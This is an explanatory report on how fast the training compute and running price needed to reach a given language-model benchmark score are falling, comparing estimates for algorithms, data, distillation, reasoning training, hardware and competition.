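In the Epoch AI newsletter in February 2026, Ho judged that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by about 10× per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 50×. This figure includes post-training, which most of the estimates capture only partly because developers publish little about it. Ho was more confident in the looser claim that the fall is "several times per year", because different methods all show rapid progress.

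A comparison of two models supports that claim without relying on a large dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's other models to calculate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b's score. The result implies progress of 2× to 5× per year. Both models come from one company and are about five years apart, so this pair largely avoids the problem with Grok 4 and GPT-5.

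Other evidence suggests that the faster rates are too high. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that developers can normally reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier models and checked it against later ones. It still held well on four of six benchmarks, and it kept rising only in mathematics. If efficiency had improved tenfold every year, later models should have exceeded the earlier boundaries on most of the benchmarks. A tenfold gain would add about 19 percentage points to a score of 50% on MMLU-Pro, for instance.

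One possible explanation is that the best developers were already efficient and the rest have been catching up. That would lower the compute a typical model uses to reach a given score without much changing the least compute any model uses to reach it. It would not explain why the smallest runs also keep getting smaller, unless those reductions are mostly at modest scores or in a few unusual models.

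The most defensible estimate is that the training compute needed to match an earlier language model falls by 2× to 10× per year. The evidence does not support a precise figure, and differences in the rate compound. Over three years, a fall of 3× per year cuts the compute needed to 1/27 of its starting level, while 10× per year cuts it to 1/1,000. Rates such as 60× per year describe record-setting small models over a short period, and nobody has shown that they apply to the leading models.

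Most of these estimates also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this is wrong because improvements so far have mostly favoured large runs. If so, the rate differs between developers, and a rate measured on large models will overstate how much compute a small laboratory can save.

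## Where do the savings in training come from?

Training costs have fallen mainly because models need fewer operations to reach the same score, and to a lesser extent because chips have become cheaper. For language models, the number of operations needed falls by a factor of 2 to 10 each year. Researchers disagree about how much of this reduction comes from better algorithms rather than better training data. The answer affects who benefits, because better algorithms may favour the largest training runs, while better data may help small models most.

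### Testing old algorithms against new ones

The 2024 trend estimate implied that, by 2023, better methods had had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern language model with 3.6 million weights, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each older version needed to reach the same loss.

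Most of the improvements were small. A newer way of encoding word positions made training 1.44 times more efficient, and a newer activation function (the operation each unit applies to its input) made it 1.17 times more efficient. The largest single gain, 1.87 times, came from a change in how the network keeps its internal numbers in a stable range. Undoing four improvements at once made the model only 1.33 times less efficient, although the effects of undoing each one separately multiply to 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in the original because the other parts don't suit it.

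They also tested the LSTM (long short-term memory), a leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and updates its memory as it goes. The Transformer, which replaced it, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. In these small experiments, a modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they could not test well at this size: about 2× for mixture-of-experts models (which run only part of the network for each token), 3× for better datasets, and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total came to about 76×, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

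### Two lines with different slopes

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. Loss falls as compute grows, and on a chart with logarithmic axes, the best results of each design lie close to a straight line. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the compute saving. The saving is the same at every scale if the lines are parallel, but it grows with compute if the Transformer's line is steeper, in which case the improvement is called scale-dependent.

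The fitted lines for loss *L* and compute *C* are:

LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 / *C*^0.067

Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 / *C*^0.093

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute a developer used. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to its own compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. The paper's first version, which Epoch AI's newsletter describes, gave an advantage of 6.3× at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶. The revised version gives 7.9× and 29× at about the same scales. The smaller changes made since 2017 hardly affect the slope.

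The paper identifies one other scale-dependent improvement, a correction to how developers divide compute between weights and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that weights and training text should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way. With 10²³ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives about 220 billion weights and 75 billion tokens. The later work's usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens per weight, gives about 29 billion weights and 580 billion tokens.

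According to the formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, this correction reduces training compute by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 at 10²³ FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the 2020 rule, but for many models it is unclear whether they did.

Extending the lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a typical notable model in 2023, gives these savings:

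| Change | Compute saving at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× |
| Rebalancing weights and text | 3.7× |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. This total differs from 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data or small errors in the slopes could explain the gap.

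Such errors matter because the extrapolation extends roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which stopped at about 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the difference between the slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with both lines' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. Researchers also spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and similar effort on LSTMs might have made their line steeper.

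The 2× estimate for mixture of experts, on the other hand, may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7× at 10²² FLOP in one and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

If most of the gain depends on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly measures how fast budgets have grown. Forethought illustrates this with figures from the first version of the paper, which put the total gain by 2025 at 21,400×. If nobody had trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155×, and the halving time would have been about 13 months instead of 7.

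The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute appear to improve by 63% per year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give for chips.

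### Better training data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could produce a fall of 10× per year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, even though their designs are fairly similar. In the Epoch AI newsletter, Ho suggests that most of the progress may come from better data.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) makes the fullest case for this view. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same design and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply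 such data, each had about $1 billion in revenue, mostly from large AI developers.

Millidge acknowledges that this argument rests on experience rather than measurement. The comparison is also imperfect, because Alibaba used more text as well as better text. Still, better text is a source of savings that studies of model design miss. Filtering out poor pages reduces the compute used on text that teaches a model little. Adding text that resembles a benchmark's tasks raises the score for a given amount of compute, though the higher score may not reflect greater general ability.

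Some controlled experiments have measured how much synthetic text speeds up training. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites one in which rewriting web pages in more structured styles made training about 3 times faster. In another, replacing about 30% of the training text with rewritten text made training 5 to 10 times faster. These figures don't include the computation another model used to rewrite the text.

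### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Distillation uses an existing model even more directly. In ordinary training, a language model learns only which token came next. In distillation, a "teacher" model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a "student" model, usually smaller, learns to reproduce these probabilities. After "This is the beginning of a beautiful", for example, the teacher may assign high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to many other words, so the student learns about all of them from one sentence.

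*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a model with half of BERT's layers and 40% fewer weights. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE's development questions, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. The model learned to imitate BERT, but it also started with copies of every second BERT layer. Starting from random weights instead lowered its score by 3.7 points, so part of its ability came directly from BERT's training.

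Epoch AI's newsletter repeats a claim that DistilBERT took only 3% of the compute used to train BERT. The 3% appears to come from Sanh and colleagues' comparison of DistilBERT with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT. They trained DistilBERT on eight chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. RoBERTa took 1,024 chips of the same type for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours, so DistilBERT took 2.9% of RoBERTa's chip-hours. RoBERTa's developers trained it for much longer than BERT, so the saving over BERT was smaller.

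Published compute counts for distilled models also usually leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Suppose training a teacher takes 100 units of compute and distilling a student from it takes 3. Counting only the student's 3 units suggests a 33-fold saving over the teacher, although the developer has used 103 units in all. If 50 students are distilled from the same teacher, each student's share of the teacher's compute is 2 units. Each student's total is then 5 units, which is still a 20-fold saving.

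Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested when distillation is worthwhile, using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. If a developer has to train a teacher just for one student, training the student in the ordinary way is more efficient. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation is more efficient up to a limit that rises with the student's size. Beyond that limit, ordinary training does at least as well. A better teacher doesn't always help, because a small student may be unable to imitate it.

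Distillation therefore lowers the cost of catching up much more than the cost of advancing the frontier, because someone must first pay for a capable teacher model. This makes it attractive to developers with small budgets. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Leading developers also benefit, by using one large model to improve several others. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that they use distillation widely in the post-training of 2026 frontier models.

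Estimates that leave out the compute used for teacher models overstate how fast training compute is falling, but this omission probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and models trained on synthetic data, and still found that training compute was falling rapidly.

### A one-off gain from reasoning training

Reasoning models improved scores greatly on some tests for little extra training compute. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, its likely reasoning counterpart. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating compute to scores among OpenAI's earlier models, used it to find the compute corresponding to o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. The result was about 9× on GPQA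 Diamond. Results on two sets of competition mathematics problems and for Anthropic's Claude models were also around 10×, although individual estimates for Claude ranged from 1× to 100×.

Part of this gain comes from shifting compute from training to inference. For the Claude models, Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale, so about 3×) to the training itself and the other half to longer thinking before each answer. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

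The benefit also depends on the task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked, and results barely changed on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Performance in mathematics improved much more, probably because a program can check the answers and so give the model a clear training signal.

The tenfold gain came from introducing a new kind of training, and this comparison doesn't show that it will recur every year. Developers have since expanded reasoning training, so later models may gain more from it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points per year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points per year for models without such training.

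### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

The performance per dollar of AI chips has risen by a factor of 1.49 per year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the cost of a fixed number of operations halves about every 21 months. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

Hardware and software savings multiply. If the compute needed for a given score falls by 3× per year and the cost of each operation falls by 1.49×, the total cost falls by about 4.5× per year and halves every five and a half months. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for about a quarter of that fall. Its share would be over a third if the compute needed fell by only 2× per year, and about 15% if it fell by 10×.

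The largest developers have used the savings to train bigger models. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5× per year. These estimates are consistent, since spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar buys about 5.2 times as much compute.

The table applies these rates to an imaginary frontier model that costs $100 million to train. It shows the cost of training a new frontier model and the cost of matching the original one, for three rates of decline in the compute needed.

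| Years later | New frontier model | Match original, compute falls 2× per year | Match original, 3× per year | Match original, 10× per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $350 million | $34 million | $22 million | $6.7 million |
| 2 | $1.2 billion | $11 million | $5 million | $450,000 |
| 3 | $4.3 billion | $3.8 million | $1.1 million | $30,000 |

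After three years, the frontier developer pays 43 times as much as at the start, while a follower pays between 0.03% and 4% of the original price. The figures in the table cover only final training runs, and they depend on recent rates continuing and on the follower being able to obtain the better methods and data. Shared software and published models make those methods and data easier to obtain.

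Leading models have also come to depend more on compute. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, compute explained 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

### Scale or data?

The scale and data explanations partly concern different measurements. The 22,000× estimate and the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues both use loss. Better data may reduce loss only slightly and still greatly improve a model's answers to science or programming questions. The scale explanation could therefore be right about loss while data explains most of the progress on benchmarks.

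Recent progress is also some evidence that the savings come from data. Ho pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Improvements that depend on scale would have had little effect then. Reasoning training could explain some of the progress, but it too relied on new collections of problems and answers.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more sceptical. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% per year. Better use of particular chips can also bring large savings, but these are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

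Byrnes also suspects that some higher estimates count the same gain twice. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving by about 4× per year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. To see how double counting could happen, suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them reduce their use from 60% to 40% of capacity. If engineers then restore it to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But the chips are only as busy as they were before the purchase, so counting both the new chips and the 1.5-fold gain overstates progress.

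Byrnes divided the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from tuning software to the chips, and 8× from better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, whereas nanochat learned from a collection of educational pages, which should help on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The figures are guesses that multiply to the right total, and Byrnes has no experience training language models. They show that the fall can be explained without thousands of new algorithms, but not how large each cause was.

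Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the contributions of data and model design directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text. They trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newer recipe by a factor of 3.7.

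Together, the 2025 recipe and data need about 15 times less compute than the 2019 pair, based on a measured joint gain of 1.57× per year over six years. If the separate savings of 12× from data and 3.7× from recipes multiplied, the reduction would be 44×. The compute savings clearly overlap, so quoting the two separate figures makes the total look larger than it was. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because their effects on benchmark scores nearly add up.

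The experiment supports the data explanation for small models since 2019, but it hardly tests the scale explanation. Its oldest recipe is GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, and Patel and Han chose the best balance of weights and text for every combination. The experiment therefore leaves out both large scale-dependent changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for larger models, which have room to also learn from poorer text. New recipes also often make very large training runs possible by preventing failures, a benefit that small runs can't show.

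A decisive experiment would repeat this comparison at several much larger scales. Millidge proposed the basic design: train an old and a new recipe on old data and on new data, using the same compute each time. Researchers would need to include an LSTM, record loss on a fixed text as well as benchmark scores, and count the compute used by any model that helped produce the data. If the scale explanation is right, the newer recipe's advantage should grow with compute even when the data stays the same. If data matters more, newer text should remain the larger source of savings in the biggest runs.

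The old dataset would have to be large enough. A run of 10²² FLOP needs about 180 billion tokens by the 20-to-1 rule, but the 2019 collection that Patel and Han used has only about 9 billion, so the model would have to train on it 20 times. With chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rent for $3 an hour, one run would cost about $21,000, which is manageable, although tuning each combination would take many more runs. At 10²⁵ FLOP, a single run would cost about $21 million, so only well-funded developers could test whether the result holds for frontier models.

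## How fast is the price of running a model at a given score falling?

Two studies that count the full cost of each answer find that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 5× to 13× per year. Other estimates range from less than 2× to 900× per year, mostly because researchers price different things. Meanwhile, the best available model has become more expensive to run.

### The cheapest route to a score

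Luke Emberson and Roodman published the 13× estimate in September 2026. They used five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. That could be a small new model or a large one on a low reasoning setting, so they compared reasoning settings and token limits as well as models.

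The 13× is an average. According to Roodman and Bye, prices fell by 7× to 10× per year on game-based puzzles and by 16× to 19× per year in mathematics. Coarser evidence suggests that prices have fallen at a similar pace since November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3.

The price of running a model at a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches that score, when it drops by 66% per quarter, a rate of 75× per year. Two years later, it drops by 32% per quarter, or 4.7× per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A business that relies on a two-year-old level of performance can therefore expect its costs to fall by closer to 5× than 13× over the next year.

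Their main example is the 75% score on GPQA Diamond mentioned in the first section. An OpenAI model that they call o3, and say was released on 31 January 2025, could reach it for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) repeats the example and also calls the first model o3. But the example probably refers to o3-mini, a smaller model that was released on 31 January, because the full o3 did not come out until April.

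The price in the example also fell much faster than average, dropping 725-fold in 18 months, or about 81-fold per year. If the decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% per quarter over two years, the price of a typical score falls about 140-fold in its first 18 months.

A single price cut probably accounts for much of the difference. Luna originally cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that the company cut both prices by 80% on 30 July 2026, to $0.20 and $1.20. The $0.0004 figure probably uses the lower prices, because the cut came just under 18 months after o3-mini's release. If so, the same answer cost $0.002 when Luna came out, and the price had fallen about 145-fold by then.

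Even at the lower price, $0.0004 pays for at most 333 output tokens, or a few short paragraphs. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens on a hard question, so Luna must have reached 75% with very little written reasoning. Part of the saving therefore came from using fewer tokens rather than from a lower price per token.

### Price per token or price per answer

In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that prices were falling 9× to 900× per year, depending on the score. They used the line-fitting method described earlier, with price per token instead of training compute.

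GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 at a price of $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. The price of scoring at least 33% therefore fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27× per year. A line fitted to all six record-setting models shows a faster fall of 40× per year.

The 900× rate comes from a much shorter period. GPT-4o scored 53% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 at $7.50 per million tokens, and Phi 4 matched that score seven months later. The fitted line falls about 53-fold over those seven months. That compounds to roughly 900-fold over a year, though no score in the data became that much cheaper to reach within twelve months.

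The estimate can depend as much on how researchers fit the trend line as on the data. For the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a halving time of 2.4 months if the fit minimises errors in price, but 1.0 month if it minimises errors in time. At those rates, the price falls by a factor of about 31 or 3,200 a year.

Price per token also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task. In 32% of comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but running it on all the tasks cost 38% more. It must have used roughly seven times as many tokens (1.38 / 0.2 = 6.9).

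This problem was probably smaller in the data that Cottier and colleagues used, which ends in February 2025. They checked six of their trends against the cost of running the whole benchmark and found similar declines. Where the two differed most, the price per token fell 400× per year and the full cost fell 200× per year, according to a passage quoted by the blogger simianwords.

### A regression on the cost of a benchmark run

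Gundlach and colleagues avoid the token problem by using the cost of a complete benchmark run. They fitted this regression:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) + β₂*t*

Here *y* is the model's score as a fraction and *t* is the date in years. The first coefficient is a constant, and β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs. For a fixed score, the price falls by a factor of exp(−β₂) each year. On GPQA Diamond, β₂ is about −1.67, so the price falls by a factor of about 5.3 each year.

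The main results leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, because a buyer would have no reason to choose it for that benchmark. Prices fell 11.7× per year on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 4.7× per year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The SWE-bench Verified result is weak because it relies on 13 data points and its 90% interval runs from 0.7× to 32×, so it is consistent with rising prices. With all models included, prices fell more slowly, by 3.8× per year on GPQA Diamond, 7.0× on AIME and 1.6× on SWE-bench Verified.

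Gundlach and colleagues also grouped models by their GPQA Diamond score. The price fell by 31× per year in the highest group and 1.7× in the lowest. This fits the slowing that Emberson and Roodman found, because models reached the highest scores most recently.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) measures the expected cost of one correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that charges 2 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 4 cents per correct answer. Gundlach and colleagues report that the lowest cost per correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 per year on MATH-500 but only 3.2 per year on the 2024 AIME problems.

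### A price index for the whole market

Zhu finds a much slower fall, of about 1.7× per year between January 2025 and July 2026. The aim was an index like those that statistical agencies use for computers, covering every listed model rather than the cheapest. Zhu estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, then related listed prices to capability and date:

ln(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

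The month effects, which show how the price of a fixed capability changes, fell by 0.51 log points per year. A fall of *x* log points divides the price by exp(*x*), so the price fell by a factor of about 1.67 per year, or 40%. Different ways of measuring capability give annual falls of 0.34 to 0.89 log points, or factors of 1.4 to 2.4. The first version of the paper, from August 2026, reported 0.73 log points, or a factor of about 2.1. Zhu later removed August 2026 from the period because prices for that month came from a different source.

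Averaging over many models explains little of the gap, though it could cause the index to miss the models that are cheapest for their capability. Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell by only 1.6× per year at the median level for models on sale in January 2025, and by 2.3× at the 75th percentile.

A larger reason is probably that the index measures price per token, so it misses the savings when Luna answers in a few hundred tokens what another model answers in thousands. Zhu's two fixed levels are also low by 2026 standards, and prices fall more slowly at levels that models reached long ago.

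Half of the index's decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap and capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered it. The index did not fall from January to July 2026, and it ends too early to reflect OpenAI's price cut for Luna. By contrast, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses the measured cost per task to estimate that a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier.

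In the first version, Zhu also concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling, the result mentioned in the first section. Zhu withdrew that conclusion in the November version. One form of the per-task index rises by 36% per year, but its 95% interval runs from a 46% fall to a more than fourfold rise. Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't be used to test the 13× estimate.

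| Study | What it prices | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 9–900× | 1.2–3.8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a complete benchmark run | about 5–10× | 3.6–5.2 months |
| Erol and colleagues | one correct answer | 3.2–24.5× | 2.6–7.1 months |
| Emberson and Roodman | the cheapest way to answer at a given score | 13× | 3.2 months |
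| Zhu | tokens at a given capability, across the market | 1.7× | 16 months |

The middle three rows are the best guide for a buyer who needs a fixed standard of work and can switch models freely. Zhu's figure is more relevant to how listed prices have changed across the market.

### Competition, hardware and algorithms

The price of using a model can fall because the model costs less to run or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate these causes. Any company with suitable chips can run these models and sell access to them, so a host that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to a cheaper one. The price of using an open-weight model should therefore follow the cost of running it.

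On AIME, the price of reaching a given score fell 11.7× per year across all models and 4.7× per year among open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the 2.5× ratio between these rates to growing competition. They also assume that the hardware for a fixed amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.4, which is close to Epoch AI's more recent estimate. Removing the hardware gains from the open-weight rate leaves about 3.3× per year for better algorithms.

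| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| More competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Total fall per year | 5.3× | 11.7× |

"Algorithms" here means everything left over, including better training data, distillation and more efficient software for running models. The two estimates are both about 3×, but their 90% intervals run from about 1.5× to 7×. Both estimates also cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell by just 1.2× per year, a smaller drop than cheaper hardware alone should have produced. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as speed or skills the benchmark does not test.

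*How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, describes two ways in which better methods lower the price. One is to reach the same quality with fewer active weights, which are the weights a model uses for each token. Both the number of operations per token and the amount of data the chip must fetch from memory are proportional to the number of active weights. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs save money this way. The other is to make each weight cheaper to use, for instance by storing intermediate results so that the model doesn't recompute them for every new token.

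That analysis compared models released at different times but used their prices in mid-2025, when every host could use current chips, which removes most of the effect of hardware. Prices for open-weight models still fell by 3× to 12× per year, depending on the method. Input tokens became cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, which limits the benefit for reasoning models because they produce many output tokens.

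Luna's price cut shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a price drop for a closed model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) presents the lower prices as efficiency gains passed on to customers. One of these gains came from a larger model in the same family, which rewrote the low-level code that runs the models on chips. OpenAI says this cut its serving costs by 20% (quoted in Willison, 2026).

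At the same profit margin, a 20% saving would support only a 20% price cut, so the rest of the 80% cut must come from other savings or a lower margin. Luna used to cost as much per input token as Anthropic's cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and now costs a fifth as much. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* attributes the cut to competition.

### Are investors paying for the fall?

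Many AI companies lose money, so their customers may be paying less than the service costs. Nils Lehr raised this objection in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, arguing that the price curve would be much flatter if it included these losses.

A constant subsidy doesn't affect how fast prices fall, because a company that always charges half of what an answer costs lowers its price at the same rate as its costs fall. Only a growing subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs, and it would have to grow enormously to explain the whole trend. If costs hadn't changed, prices falling 13× per year would have left customers paying 1/169 of the cost after two years. If companies had gone from charging the full cost to charging half of it over three years, costs would still have fallen about 10× per year.

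Open-weight prices for a given score fell by more than 4× per year on both GPQA Diamond and AIME, and subsidies are unlikely to explain much of that fall. A company that hosts somebody else's model has little reason to sell access at a loss for long, because customers can easily switch to another host of the same model. Gundlach and colleagues also excluded models listed at a price of zero, which were probably promotions. Subsidies could explain part of the faster fall among closed models, since the study cannot distinguish subsidies from smaller profit margins.

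This doesn't show that AI companies cover all their costs. A company hosting an open-weight model doesn't pay to train it, so we can't tell from its prices whether the developer will ever recover the training cost. Some hosts may also have investors willing to accept losses.

Energy use provides a check that does not depend on prices. Gundlach and colleagues cite measurements by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who found that better models made local AI systems 3.1 times as energy-efficient between 2023 and 2025 on unchanged hardware, or about 1.8× per year. This confirms that running models has become more efficient, though more slowly than the 3× per year estimated from prices.

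### Why the best models cost more

The cost of running the best available model rises by 3× to 18× per year, partly because newer models are larger and write more before answering. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement in scores came from this extra spending. They measured progress in ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), the transformed score from their price regression. On GPQA Diamond, this measure rose by 1.30 per year among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. After adjusting for the cost of each run, the rise was 0.68 per year. A score of 50% would rise to 79% after a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second.

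Extra spending mattered less on AIME, where the rate of progress fell from 2.6 to 2.2 per year after the same adjustment. This may be because developers improved mathematical skills through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the results. That raises training costs but does not directly make the finished model more expensive to run. The share of progress due to extra spending is uncertain, however, because adjusting for cost made no difference to the rate among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond.

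Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the high cost of a new capability may not last, because the dollar cost of a given capability falls rapidly. At the average rate of 13× per year, a task that costs $3,000 when a model first completes it would cost about $18 two years later.

### The falling cost of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are an unusually clear case because their organiser, ARC Prize, publishes the cost per task alongside the score. Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The system must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

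In December 2024, OpenAI tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1. It scored 75.7% on a low-compute setting and about 88% on a high-compute one. In a study that year by LeGris and colleagues at New York University, crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. The preview was tested on different, hidden tasks, so the comparison is rough, but 75.7% is probably above the average crowd worker's score.

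Eleven months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 72.8% for 67 cents per task. Aigazine reports that the preview cost $200 per task on its low setting, which makes GPT-5.1 about 300 times cheaper for a slightly lower score.

The 300× depends on an uncertain starting price. OpenAI never sold the preview, so its cost is an estimate. For the high setting, published estimates include $3,000 per task, which Gundlach and colleagues cite, and $4,500. The high setting used 172 times as much compute as the low one. If cost is proportional to compute, these figures are inconsistent with the $200 estimate:

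| Starting estimate | Implied cost, high setting | Implied cost, low setting | Fall to GPT-5.1's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 on low | $34,400 | $200 | 297× |
| $4,500 on high | $4,500 | $26 | 39× |
| $3,000 on high | $3,000 | $17 | 26× |

Even the smallest of these falls is faster than the average of 13× per year.

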